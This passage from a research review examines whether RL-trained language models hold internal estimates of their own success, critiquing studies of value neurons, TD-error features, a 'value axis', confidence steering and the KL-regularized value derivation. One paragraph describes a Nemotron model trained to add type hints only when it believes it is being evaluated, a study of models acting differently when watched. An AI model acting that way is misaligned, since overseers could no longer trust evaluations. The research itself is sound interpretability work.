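To test whether the model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, one of the two RLVR models made from Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen in four other ways, including by a probe trained to predict the next token, by largest weights, and by Wanda, a technique for shrinking networks that considers both weights and activations. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent. The intact model scored 75.2%.

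| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average change | −54.9 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −3.6 | −9.4 |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates for something. The next-token probe is a useful control because it shows that the selection procedure doesn't pick out fragile coordinates for every probe target. But the collapse at layer 5 is so general that it is weak evidence that the model depends on the success estimate a probe decodes from these coordinates.

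Xu and colleagues tried to show that the damage was specific to reasoning. After they zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on GSM8K and 16 on the science questions. On one test of factual recall it rose by 3.6 points, and on another it fell by 3.0.

Answer length could explain much of this pattern. Suppose the damage gives the model a 0.2% chance at each token of making an error it can't recover from. A 5-token answer would avoid such an error 99% of the time, but a 400-token solution would do so only 45% of the time. Slight general damage would therefore look like a specific loss of reasoning. Removal also did the least harm to mathematics at layer 2. At layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, factual recall might have collapsed too, but the paper doesn't report that test.

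A few very large activations could be a more direct cause of the damage. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing a few of these in Llama 2 models made next-token predictions drastically worse, while zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. The large activations act as constant biases that later layers rely on. Researchers can test for this by setting such an activation to its average instead of zero, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains. If the model still works, it depended on the activation's constant value, not on information about the particular input.

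*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen-2.5-7B, from which Xu and colleagues' main test model was trained. The researchers found the direction along which the hidden states varied most and set each state's position along it to the overall average. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 4,600. Doing the same to random directions had almost no effect.

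Using the average for each token position instead of the overall average removed all of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B but only part of it in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama therefore depended heavily on that direction, but not on any information the direction carried about the particular text.

Xu and colleagues ran a control for large activations. At layer 2, zeroing the massive activations changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points on MATH500, GSM8K and the science questions. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", another kind of outlier coordinate, lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on MATH500 and 11.4 on GSM8K. Both effects are far smaller than that of zeroing the value neurons. However, massive activations appear only after the first few layers, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer in each model. If that layer comes after layer 2 in this model, the control had little to remove,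 and zeroing value neurons at layer 2 might still stop the large activations from forming later. Xu and colleagues ran no such control at layers 3 to 5, where they saw the largest losses. Zeroing the coordinates chosen by Wanda at layer 3 lowered accuracy by 27 points, so removing coordinates selected without regard to reward can also do serious harm.

A stronger design would compare removing the value neurons with removing other coordinates that harm ordinary text prediction just as much, and test whether reasoning suffers less when the other coordinates are removed. Kong et al. (2026) made a similar comparison in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They disabled a small group of neurons that they believed to be important for grammar, and compared this with an intervention on other neurons that made the model equally bad at predicting text. Disabling the first group did more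 harm to grammar and less to other abilities.

Xu and colleagues describe the removal results as causal evidence in their abstract, but as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence" in the main text. They say large activations may confound the results, and they don't know whether probes trained on different rollouts would select the same neurons. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but don't give its results.

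The paper also reports that zeroing value neurons in early layers of the 14B model disrupted the pattern of coordinate 1,517, while zeroing random neurons barely affected it. But this test removed 20% of the coordinates rather than 1%. Removing that many would probably change how most coordinates in later layers behave, and the paper doesn't compare coordinate 1,517 with any others.

### Similar signals without reward training

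An earlier experiment found signals resembling TD errors in a model that, according to the researchers, had only learned to predict the next token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a small game described in its prompt. In each of 30 rounds, the model chose left or right, saw either an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. Choices in the first seven rounds were random, and the prompt included a record of earlier rounds. The model's weights never changed, so it could learn only from that record.

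The 70B model scored well above chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Its choices resembled those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The algorithm learns from the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a discount close to 1. Suppose the program values "right" at 2 points, and it leads to the orange, from which the best choice is worth 6. The move itself earns nothing, but the error is about 0 + 6 − 2 = +4. A simpler program that cared only about immediate points matched the model's choices less well.

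To look for such errors inside Llama, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns by minimising

‖h − h̃‖² + β × (sum of feature activations)².

Here h is the hidden state and h̃ is its reconstruction from the features. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden state and can involve many coordinates, so the method, unlike Xu and colleagues' search, doesn't require a quantity to be confined to a few coordinates. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 80 layers and compared its features with the errors of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices.

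The feature that correlated most with the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the researchers changed the game's rules partway through and the model got an unexpected result. Setting this feature to zero lowered the model's score and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Zeroing the layer 34 feature that correlated least with the TD error did not make the choices less like those of Q-learning.

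In a second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning programs on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when the rewards were random. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error, and zeroing them made the predictions noticeably worse.

The third task had no rewards. The model read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which nodes are likely to come up later, and features again matched its errors, with correlations of up to 0.60. Zeroing the best-matching feature reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% (the highest possible was 25%). The signals may therefore be part of a general method for predicting sequences, including those that contain points.

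In the published version of the paper, Demircan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that Llama just repeats moves from the most successful earlier round. They switched to a 7 × 7 grid with a new starting position each time. A program that copied the best round did no better than chance on this grid, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. Most of the results also held for Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, though neither played the first game as well as Llama.

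The removal tests share a weakness with those on value neurons. The feature least correlated with the TD error might hardly affect the hidden state, so removing it could be harmless for that reason alone. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, used a stricter control, comparing the removal of features with random changes of the same size. They studied Qwen3-4B and a version trained by GRPO on mathematics, using a sparse autoencoder that analyzes both models at once. Features specific to one model reappeared when they repeated the analysis with new random seeds, but removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect relative to the control in 100 paired tests. A test of that size could have missed a small effect.

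Theory supports the idea that a transformer can do this kind of learning while processing a prompt. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that, with suitable weights, each layer can carry out one round of temporal-difference learning on the examples in the prompt. The proof doesn't show that Llama has such weights. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B wrote several pieces of text and received a score of 1 or 10 for each. Many of its attention heads, the parts that select which earlier text to use, attended more to the high-scoring pieces, while others attended more to the low-scoring ones.

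A model can therefore acquire signals like TD errors without training on reward. But these signals concern points that appear in the prompt, whereas the reward in RLVR never appears in the text. To forecast that reward, a model would have to draw on knowledge of its own abilities. Llama's game-playing makes it more plausible that pretraining supplies some of the mechanisms for such a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast exists.

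### The comparison with dopamine cells

In animals, many dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues named certain coordinates after these cells because they rise and fall with the TD error in a similar way. They chose the coordinates with trained probes, and they state that the analogy doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

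The comparison reasonably describes what the activity correlates with, though the correlation is weak (0.28 on selected steps). It doesn't extend to the activity's effects. Neuroscientists generally think dopamine helps change the connections between brain cells, so that the animal chooses differently next time. A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes a solution, and Xu and colleagues don't show that the activity of these coordinates has any role in training. The features in Llama are somewhat closer to a learning signal, since removing one made the model worse at learning from earlier rounds.

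## Does the model act on its own estimate?

Xu and colleagues' removal tests damaged the model too broadly to show that it uses an estimate of its own success. Steering is a more precise test, in which researchers try to raise or lower the supposed estimate by adding a chosen vector to the model's hidden states as it writes. They then check whether the model becomes more or less likely to persist, recheck its work or decline to answer.

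### A direction from a guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a vector in Qwen3-8B using a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player gets +1 for satisfying the rule and −1 otherwise, with up to five attempts per paragraph. The rule stays the same throughout a game, so the player can learn it from the feedback. In one example, the player tries the past tense and gets −1, then adds a dash and gets +1. On the next paragraph, it includes a dash in its first attempt.

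Qwen3-8B did not play the game itself. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games in Qwen's style, with 50 different rules, so that they could choose when the player discovered the rule. They then recorded Qwen's hidden states as it processed the text. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they separated the tokens before the rule was met from those after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the dash is the dividing point. The "value axis" is the difference between the two average hidden states, averaged over all games:

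v = average over games of (mean h after − mean h before)

A text's score is the average cosine between its hidden states and v, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). On 25 new rules, the score distinguished tokens after the dividing point from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22.

This high AUROC does not show that the axis measures value. Tokens after the dividing point always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also separate them from the tokens before it. The player has also worked out the rule by then, so a +1 should be very likely even before the dash. If its probability rises from 0.97 to 1, the TD error is only 0.03. The axis therefore contrasts text that has met a requirement with text that has not met it yet, rather than likely success with likely failure. Evidence that it tracks success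 has to come from other tasks.

### Confidence, backtracking and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve 455 AIME problems, then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" When they supplied the reply themselves, the score was higher on "yes" than on "no". Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" reversed this, so the axis doesn't respond only to agreement. They also sampled 100 replies per problem. The score just before the reply separated the problems where Qwen usually expressed confidence from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. However, this test concerns what Qwen said about its answers, and they don't report how well the score predicted whether those answers were right.

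The score was also lower in the 1,584 of 4,550 solutions that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Hard problems could produce both low scores and more rechecking. But the score also fell sharply just before the model backtracked, and difficulty alone cannot easily explain a sudden change within one solution.

The results on code give more reason for doubt. For 225 programming problems, the researchers compared a correct solution with versions they had altered in four ways. The correct solution tended to score higher than each kind of altered version. The largest gaps came from shuffling the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and from shortening variable names to single characters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors produced smaller gaps. Renaming variables consistently does not stop a program from working, so an estimate of success should respond more to a bug than to shorter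 names. The axis may therefore partly measure how natural the code looks.

### Steering towards high and low value

To steer the model, Jiang and colleagues changed the hidden state at layer 21 for every token:

h ← h + αv̂

Here v̂ is the value axis scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and direction of steering. With positive α, Qwen's outputs more often predicted that a partial AIME solution would reach the right answer, and they contained less backtracking. Negative α had the opposite effects. In programming, positive steering gave shorter solutions with fewer comments, and negative steering gave longer ones with rambling explanations. Steering along the corresponding axis at several later layers had similar effects.

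These graded effects from steering both ways are much better evidence of a causal role than a general collapse in performance. They show that the direction influences persistence and expressed confidence. But a direction that controlled only how assured or hesitant the writing sounds would also produce fewer "Waits", fewer comments and more claims to be right. To test whether the direction represents estimated success or only tone, researchers could steer the model and then give it a choice that does not depend on tone, such as whether to keep its solution or accept a small penalty to start again.

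Jiang and colleagues also don't report whether steering changed the model's accuracy. If the model relies on a useful estimate, false confidence should make it keep some wrong answers, and false doubt should make it abandon some good approaches. Counting how often the model backtracks does not show whether it backtracks in the attempts that need it. Kirin measured accuracy and found no consistent change from steering.

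### How further training moves the axis

Jiang and colleagues next used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another in pairs of examples. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", to other items in a list. The preferred word had the highest score on the value axis in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. This share rose for 44 of the 50 words. Training ten models to avoid a word made that word more likely to have the lowest score (27.3%, up from 21.9%).

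The trained models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. In most trials, some other word had the highest score even though the model would usually have chosen the preferred one. The value axis does not seem to determine the choice. Steering an option in the user's list upwards along this axis did not make the original model choose it more often. Steering with a different axis, built by comparing paragraphs before and after the first +1, raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this second axis reflects how good something is, while the value axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course.

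Preferences also affected an unrelated task. When asked to use their preferred word in the names in a program, the 20 models tested wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments. Other words had little effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. This resembles the effect of steering, but again the measured change is in the programs' style, not their quality.

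Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K or on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, raised the scores of answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not the scores of answers to MATH questions. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence within the trained subject. According to the main text, they measured the scores on reference answers, which are correct before and after training, but the appendix describes them as the model's own answers. If the main text is right, familiarity with the style of the answers could explain the rise.

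In their last case study, Jiang and colleagues used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI models. Those researchers had also trained it to add type hints to its code only during evaluations. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for this model. Just before the model replied, prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on this axis than prompts that mentioned deployment. The original model showed almost no difference. The trained model may have associated evaluation with reward, or the evaluation task may have had a clearer requirement, to add type hints.

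The paper doesn't test whether pretraining or later training produced the axis. Qwen3-8B learned its reasoning largely by imitating larger models, so the axis is not direct evidence of what training on outcome rewards produces. Jiang and colleagues note that it resembles an axis that Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found in models trained by reinforcement learning.

### A stored judgement of the answer

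Short factual questions allow more precise tests, because researchers can identify where a model judges its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request to state its confidence. The experiments suggest that Gemma stores a judgement of its answer at the line break immediately after the answer, before it processes the request, and retrieves that judgement later.

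In one test, replacing the hidden state at the line break in a question Gemma answered with high confidence with the hidden state from a low-confidence question lowered Gemma's stated confidence. The reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. The same swaps at the next token had no such effect, even though a probe could also decode confidence and correctness there.

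The stored judgement contains more information than the probabilities Gemma assigned to the words of its answer. Hidden states at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on those probabilities. There was also evidence of a stored judgement in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although its reasoning text contained much of the same information.

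Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether this judgement helps Gemma find mistakes. They showed the model its answers, asked whether each was correct, and then asked it to answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

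The researchers then corrupted Gemma's representation of the answer. This reduced d′, a measure of how well its verdicts distinguished right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09, where zero means no discrimination. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at a single layer, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. However, erasing only this state had no effect. The last token of the answer carried overlapping information, and erasing both states at one middle layer did more damage than erasing the answer token's state alone. A removal test can therefore miss a signal that the model uses if the model also stores it elsewhere.

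### Deciding whether to answer

An estimate is more useful if it guides decisions even when nobody asks for it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether this happens. Models had to answer in the first round and could decline in the second. GPT-4o's first-round confidence predicted which questions it would decline, with roughly ten times the standardized effect of question difficulty or the other predictors tested.

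When the researchers told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose. But it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

The study's steering result looks even stronger. Pushing Gemma towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of questions, while pushing it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. Without steering, it declined 28.2%. But the researchers built the steering vector by comparing questions with high and low values of

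m = highest probability of any answer − probability of declining.

Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when m was below zero. A vector that raises m will therefore reduce declining almost by definition. The same problem affects the finding that changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the steering effect, because those changes were measured as changes in m. The experiment shows that the direction controls the decision, but not that it represents an independent estimate of success.

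The first-round measurements avoid this problem because the models could not yet decline. They support the view that models use confidence, although the evidence is correlational. Gemma's hidden state before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as its calibrated confidence (0.62), so the measurements don't suggest that Gemma has hidden access to the truth. Any further information about correctness in the hidden state did not help predict when Gemma declined.

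### A probe that could not repair the reasoning

There is weaker evidence that models use their own estimates in multi-step mathematics. For *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect errors from the last hidden state of a completed solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 even for wrong solutions. Four kinds of intervention brought little or no improvement, and the researchers concluded that the signal was "diagnostic, not causal". *It's the Problem, Not the Path* cites this work as evidence that probe signals are difficult to use causally.

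In the first intervention, Yuan and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the hidden states:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the direction that predicts errors. Setting α = 1 erases the component along ŵ, and α = 2 reverses it. Erasing the component changed accuracy from 53% to 55% for the 3B model and from 60% to 61% for the 7B model. So the models did not depend on that direction for their accuracy, though the same information could have been present in other directions or layers.

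The second intervention used the probe to choose among several attempts at a problem. The table gives accuracy in percent for 12 attempts. "Any correct" is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Model | Random choice | Probe's choice | Majority vote | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

This is effectively a within-problem test, and the probe does poorly on it. Its high AUROC for the 3B model may therefore come largely from differences in difficulty between problems. Yuan and colleagues did find that wrong attempts had higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem in four models. The gaps in their table range from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, although their text gives 0.55 to 0.83. If the scores were normally distributed, the gaps in the table would correspond to within-problem AUROCs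 of about 0.54 to 0.69. For a distilled DeepSeek model, right attempts had higher error scores than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant, with only 14 usable problems.

In the third intervention, the models were asked to revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, while revising only the wrong ones raised it by just 1 point. The models could seldom correct their errors, so even knowing exactly which solutions were wrong would hardly have helped them. A model's failure to improve by revising is therefore weak evidence that it ignores its own estimate.

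The fourth intervention inserted hidden states from correct attempts into new attempts. Blending the inserted and original states equally reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero and made its output incoherent, so the test is weak evidence about the error signal in particular. Subtracting the error direction in the same experiment raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which doesn't fit the conclusion that every intervention failed. But those two accuracies are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

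### Recovering from inserted errors

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models can correct some mistakes without mentioning them. They started the model's reasoning with a passage that contained an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in another 20.1%.

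To test whether the models had ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem again, Phan and colleagues hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery still occurred. This makes a completely fresh solution less likely, though the flawed reasoning may have contained enough of the original numbers for the models to redo the calculation.

Models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. On the original GSM8K questions, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning ended with a wrong answer 17.5% of the time, and the model then gave the right final answer in about one in nine of those cases. But a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds difficult, while the researchers also inserted errors into problems it could easily solve. The difference in recovery rates may therefore reflect the model's ability to fix errors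 more than its ability to detect them.

The researchers then computed a "critique vector", the average difference in hidden states between silent recoveries and ordinary correct answers. Adding this vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. Unlike the value-axis experiments, this shows that steering can change whether the model reaches the right answer. The result is good evidence that models use an internal signal related to error correction, but that signal could prompt corrections without representing the probability of success.

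The vector helped much less on problems without inserted errors. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, for example, the largest gain was 3.4 points, about one question. The GSM8K results are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives Qwen3-4B's normal accuracy as 57.7% in this test but 96% elsewhere.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct "yet fail to exploit it". Their main reason is that models keep reasoning after reaching a correct answer, so using a probe to stop them early could save 24% of the tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave.

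Some of this apparent waste could be a sensible response to outcome rewards. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its answer has a 95% chance of being right. Another check would correct one wrong answer in ten and never spoil a right one, so it would raise the chance to 95.5%. If training rewards only the final answer and doesn't penalize length, the check raises expected reward by 0.005, so a model could use a perfect estimate and still keep checking. If each check instead carried a penalty of 0.01, the model should stop, because the penalty would exceed the gain.

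Early stopping is also weak evidence that the model has an unused estimate of correctness. *DyCon* (2026) describes a small network trained to predict from a model's hidden states when the model first reached the correct answer. Using the network to stop early saved many tokens, but it often responded to phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion" instead of the point where the model solved the problem.

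A stronger test of whether the model ignores its estimate would penalize it for each extra token and compare attempts at the same problem. If the model spent as long checking answers with high internal estimates as those with low ones, even when checking reduced its expected reward, that would be good evidence that it was not using the estimate to decide when to stop.

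## Does a policy trained on outcome reward contain a value function mathematically?

In one idealised case, the token probabilities of a model trained on outcome rewards determine how its prospects of success change as it writes an answer. Some researchers have therefore argued that a trained language model contains a value function, regardless of what probes find in its hidden states. The derivation also shows which part of the value function the policy does not determine.

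### From a penalty to a value function

The idealised case needs a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

E[r] − b × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the outcome reward and b is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would seldom write.

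Take a single token choice first. Let Q(a) be the value of the text once token a is added. The policy has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − b Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

Now define Z = Σ π_ref(a) e^(Q(a)/b) and consider the candidate π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(Q(a)/b) / Z. Rearranging gives Q(a) = b log(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) + b log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

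b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*),

an identity that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses as the starting point for a training method. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. The best achievable score is b log Z, which serves as the value V*(s) of the current text s. The rearranged equation then becomes

b log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

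Stars mark quantities for the optimal policy. The right-hand side is the advantage of token a, so anyone with both models can compute any token's advantage from two probabilities.

The same result extends to whole answers by working backwards from the end, where the value of a finished answer is its reward. Adding a token to a text simply gives a longer text, so Q*(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_{t+1}), and each log-ratio (times b) is the TD error V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t). When the log-ratios are added up over the first t tokens, the intermediate values cancel:

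b × (sum of log-ratios up to s_t) = V*(s_t) − V*(s_0).

Working backwards also gives a formula for the value, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) sets out: V*(s) = b log E_ref[e^(r/b) | s]. The average is over answers that the reference model would write from s. If it succeeds with probability p, then e^(r/b) is e^(1/b) with probability p and 1 otherwise, so

V*(s) = b log(1 + p(e^(1/b) − 1)).

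V* is the highest achievable expected reward minus the penalty. It rises with p, the reference model's chance of success, but isn't itself a probability. The trained policy's chance of success can be calculated from p, because the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success from every state by e^(1/b). With b = 1 and p = 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72, a 73% chance. In the ideal case, V* therefore determines the value function in the ordinary sense.

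### The missing starting level

Suppose b = 1 and the reference model starts its answer with token A or token B, with probability 0.5 each. It succeeds 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. Since e − 1 is 1.718, the weights are 1 + 0.8 × 1.718 = 2.375 for A and 1 + 0.2 × 1.718 = 1.344 for B. The optimal policy picks A with probability 2.375 / (2.375 + 1.344) = 0.639.

On a second, harder prompt, the reference model succeeds 44.7% of the time after A and never after B. The weights are 1.768 for A and 1 for B, and the optimal policy again picks A with probability 0.639.

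| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's success after A | 0.80 | 0.447 |
| Reference model's success after B | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reference model's success from the prompt | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| V* after A | 0.865 | 0.570 |
| V* after B | 0.295 | 0 |
| V* at the prompt | 0.620 | 0.325 |
| Change in V* from choosing A | +0.245 | +0.245 |
| Change in V* from choosing B | −0.325 | −0.325 |
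| Optimal probability of A | 0.639 | 0.639 |

We can tell from the probabilities at the first choice that A improves the model's prospects by 0.245 and B worsens them by 0.325, but not whether the reference model solves the problem half the time or less than a quarter of the time. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that any amount that depends only on the state cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

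In the extreme case, the reference model always solves one problem and never solves another. No token changes the outcome on either problem, so every advantage is zero and the optimal policy matches the reference model on both, although V* is 1 at the first prompt and 0 at the second.

We can calculate the missing level from a graded answer. The log-ratios of a finished answer add up to (r − V*(s_0)) / b, so with b = 1 the log-ratios of a wrong answer total −0.620 on the first prompt and −0.325 on the second. But this calculation needs the answer and its grade, so it can't predict success from the prompt alone.

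The sum of ideal log-ratios would perfectly rank partial answers to the same problem by their chance of success, but it is zero at the start of every problem, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is. A probe that only detects difficulty does the opposite, distinguishing between problems but not between partial answers to the same one.

### A language model as a Q-function

The best-known version of the argument is Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, whose subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". The Q-function here is Q*(s, a). A language model's raw outputs, called logits, are one number per token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The optimal policy has the same form, with values in place of logits. (Rafailov and colleagues count the penalty term b log π_ref as part of Q, so the logits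 correspond to Q directly.)

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each optimal Q-function belongs to exactly one reward function. Every language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward. This is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle suggests, because it also applies to a network with random weights. The proof finds a reward that fits the model, and they note that this reward may not be well behaved. Whether the logits contain any information about correct answers depends entirely on training.

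Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-function they define. A model could in principle use that constant to encode the value of the state, but the training objective does not favor this.

Rafailov and colleagues were mainly interested in DPO, which never needs the starting value V*(s_0). Both answers in a DPO pair respond to the same prompt, so V*(s_0) cancels when training compares their scores. Their derivation assumes that the probability that people prefer one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in total reward, that each token determines the next state, and that the policy is exactly optimal. Reading a log-ratio as a change in value also requires assuming that all the reward comes at the end. If some of it came earlier, the log-ratio would combine that reward with the change in value, and knowing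 the policy would not be enough to separate them.

Rafailov and colleagues support their claim that log-ratios identify important tokens with an illustration. In a summary of a post about a job interview, they changed a salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO, the log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. They describe this as an early qualitative sign, and it concerns factual errors in a summary rather than the chance of solving a problem.

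### Scoring steps without step labels

The most practical use of this mathematics has been to build process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Training one normally requires a label for each step. Math-Shepherd, a standard method, gets these labels by sampling continuations. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra rollouts.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to avoid this cost. They trained a language model π_θ on complete solutions labelled right or wrong, using

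r_θ(y) = b log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

as the score of a solution. After training, the same log-ratio, summed over only part of a solution, scores that part. They call the result an implicit process reward model. They prove that the score of a partial solution is

b log E_ref[e^(r_θ(y)/b) | partial solution],

which has the same form as V*.

However, the reward in this formula is r_θ, the model's own score, not the true reward. The formula holds for any two language models that share a vocabulary. This is because, given the partial solution, averaging π_θ / π_ref for the remaining text over the reference model's continuations adds up π_θ's probabilities, which sum to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the scores of complete solutions, but not that either is accurate.

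Because the level is missing, these scores are also not calibrated forecasts, although they can rank answers to the same problem. The score at the prompt is always zero, so e^(r_θ/b) has to average 1 over answers sampled from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues set b to 0.05. If the reference model solves a problem 80% of the time, the average score of its right answers can then be at most 0.05 × log(1/0.8) = 0.011. One of the paper's training objectives uses the logistic function to convert the score into a probability that the answer is right, and this converts 0.011 to only 50.3%.

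The main test required only ranking, because the scorers had to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem. The scorers were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three different models wrote the solutions. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions, the version trained with the DPO objective chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time and the version trained with a cross-entropy objective did so 48.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for Yuan and colleagues' own implementation of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation to develop.

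About three-fifths of the total gain came from ordinary likelihood. A single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average, and choosing by the reference model's probabilities, with no further training, raised this to 45.8%. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could leave out the reference model when scoring with little or no loss of accuracy, even though the theory defines the scores as ratios.

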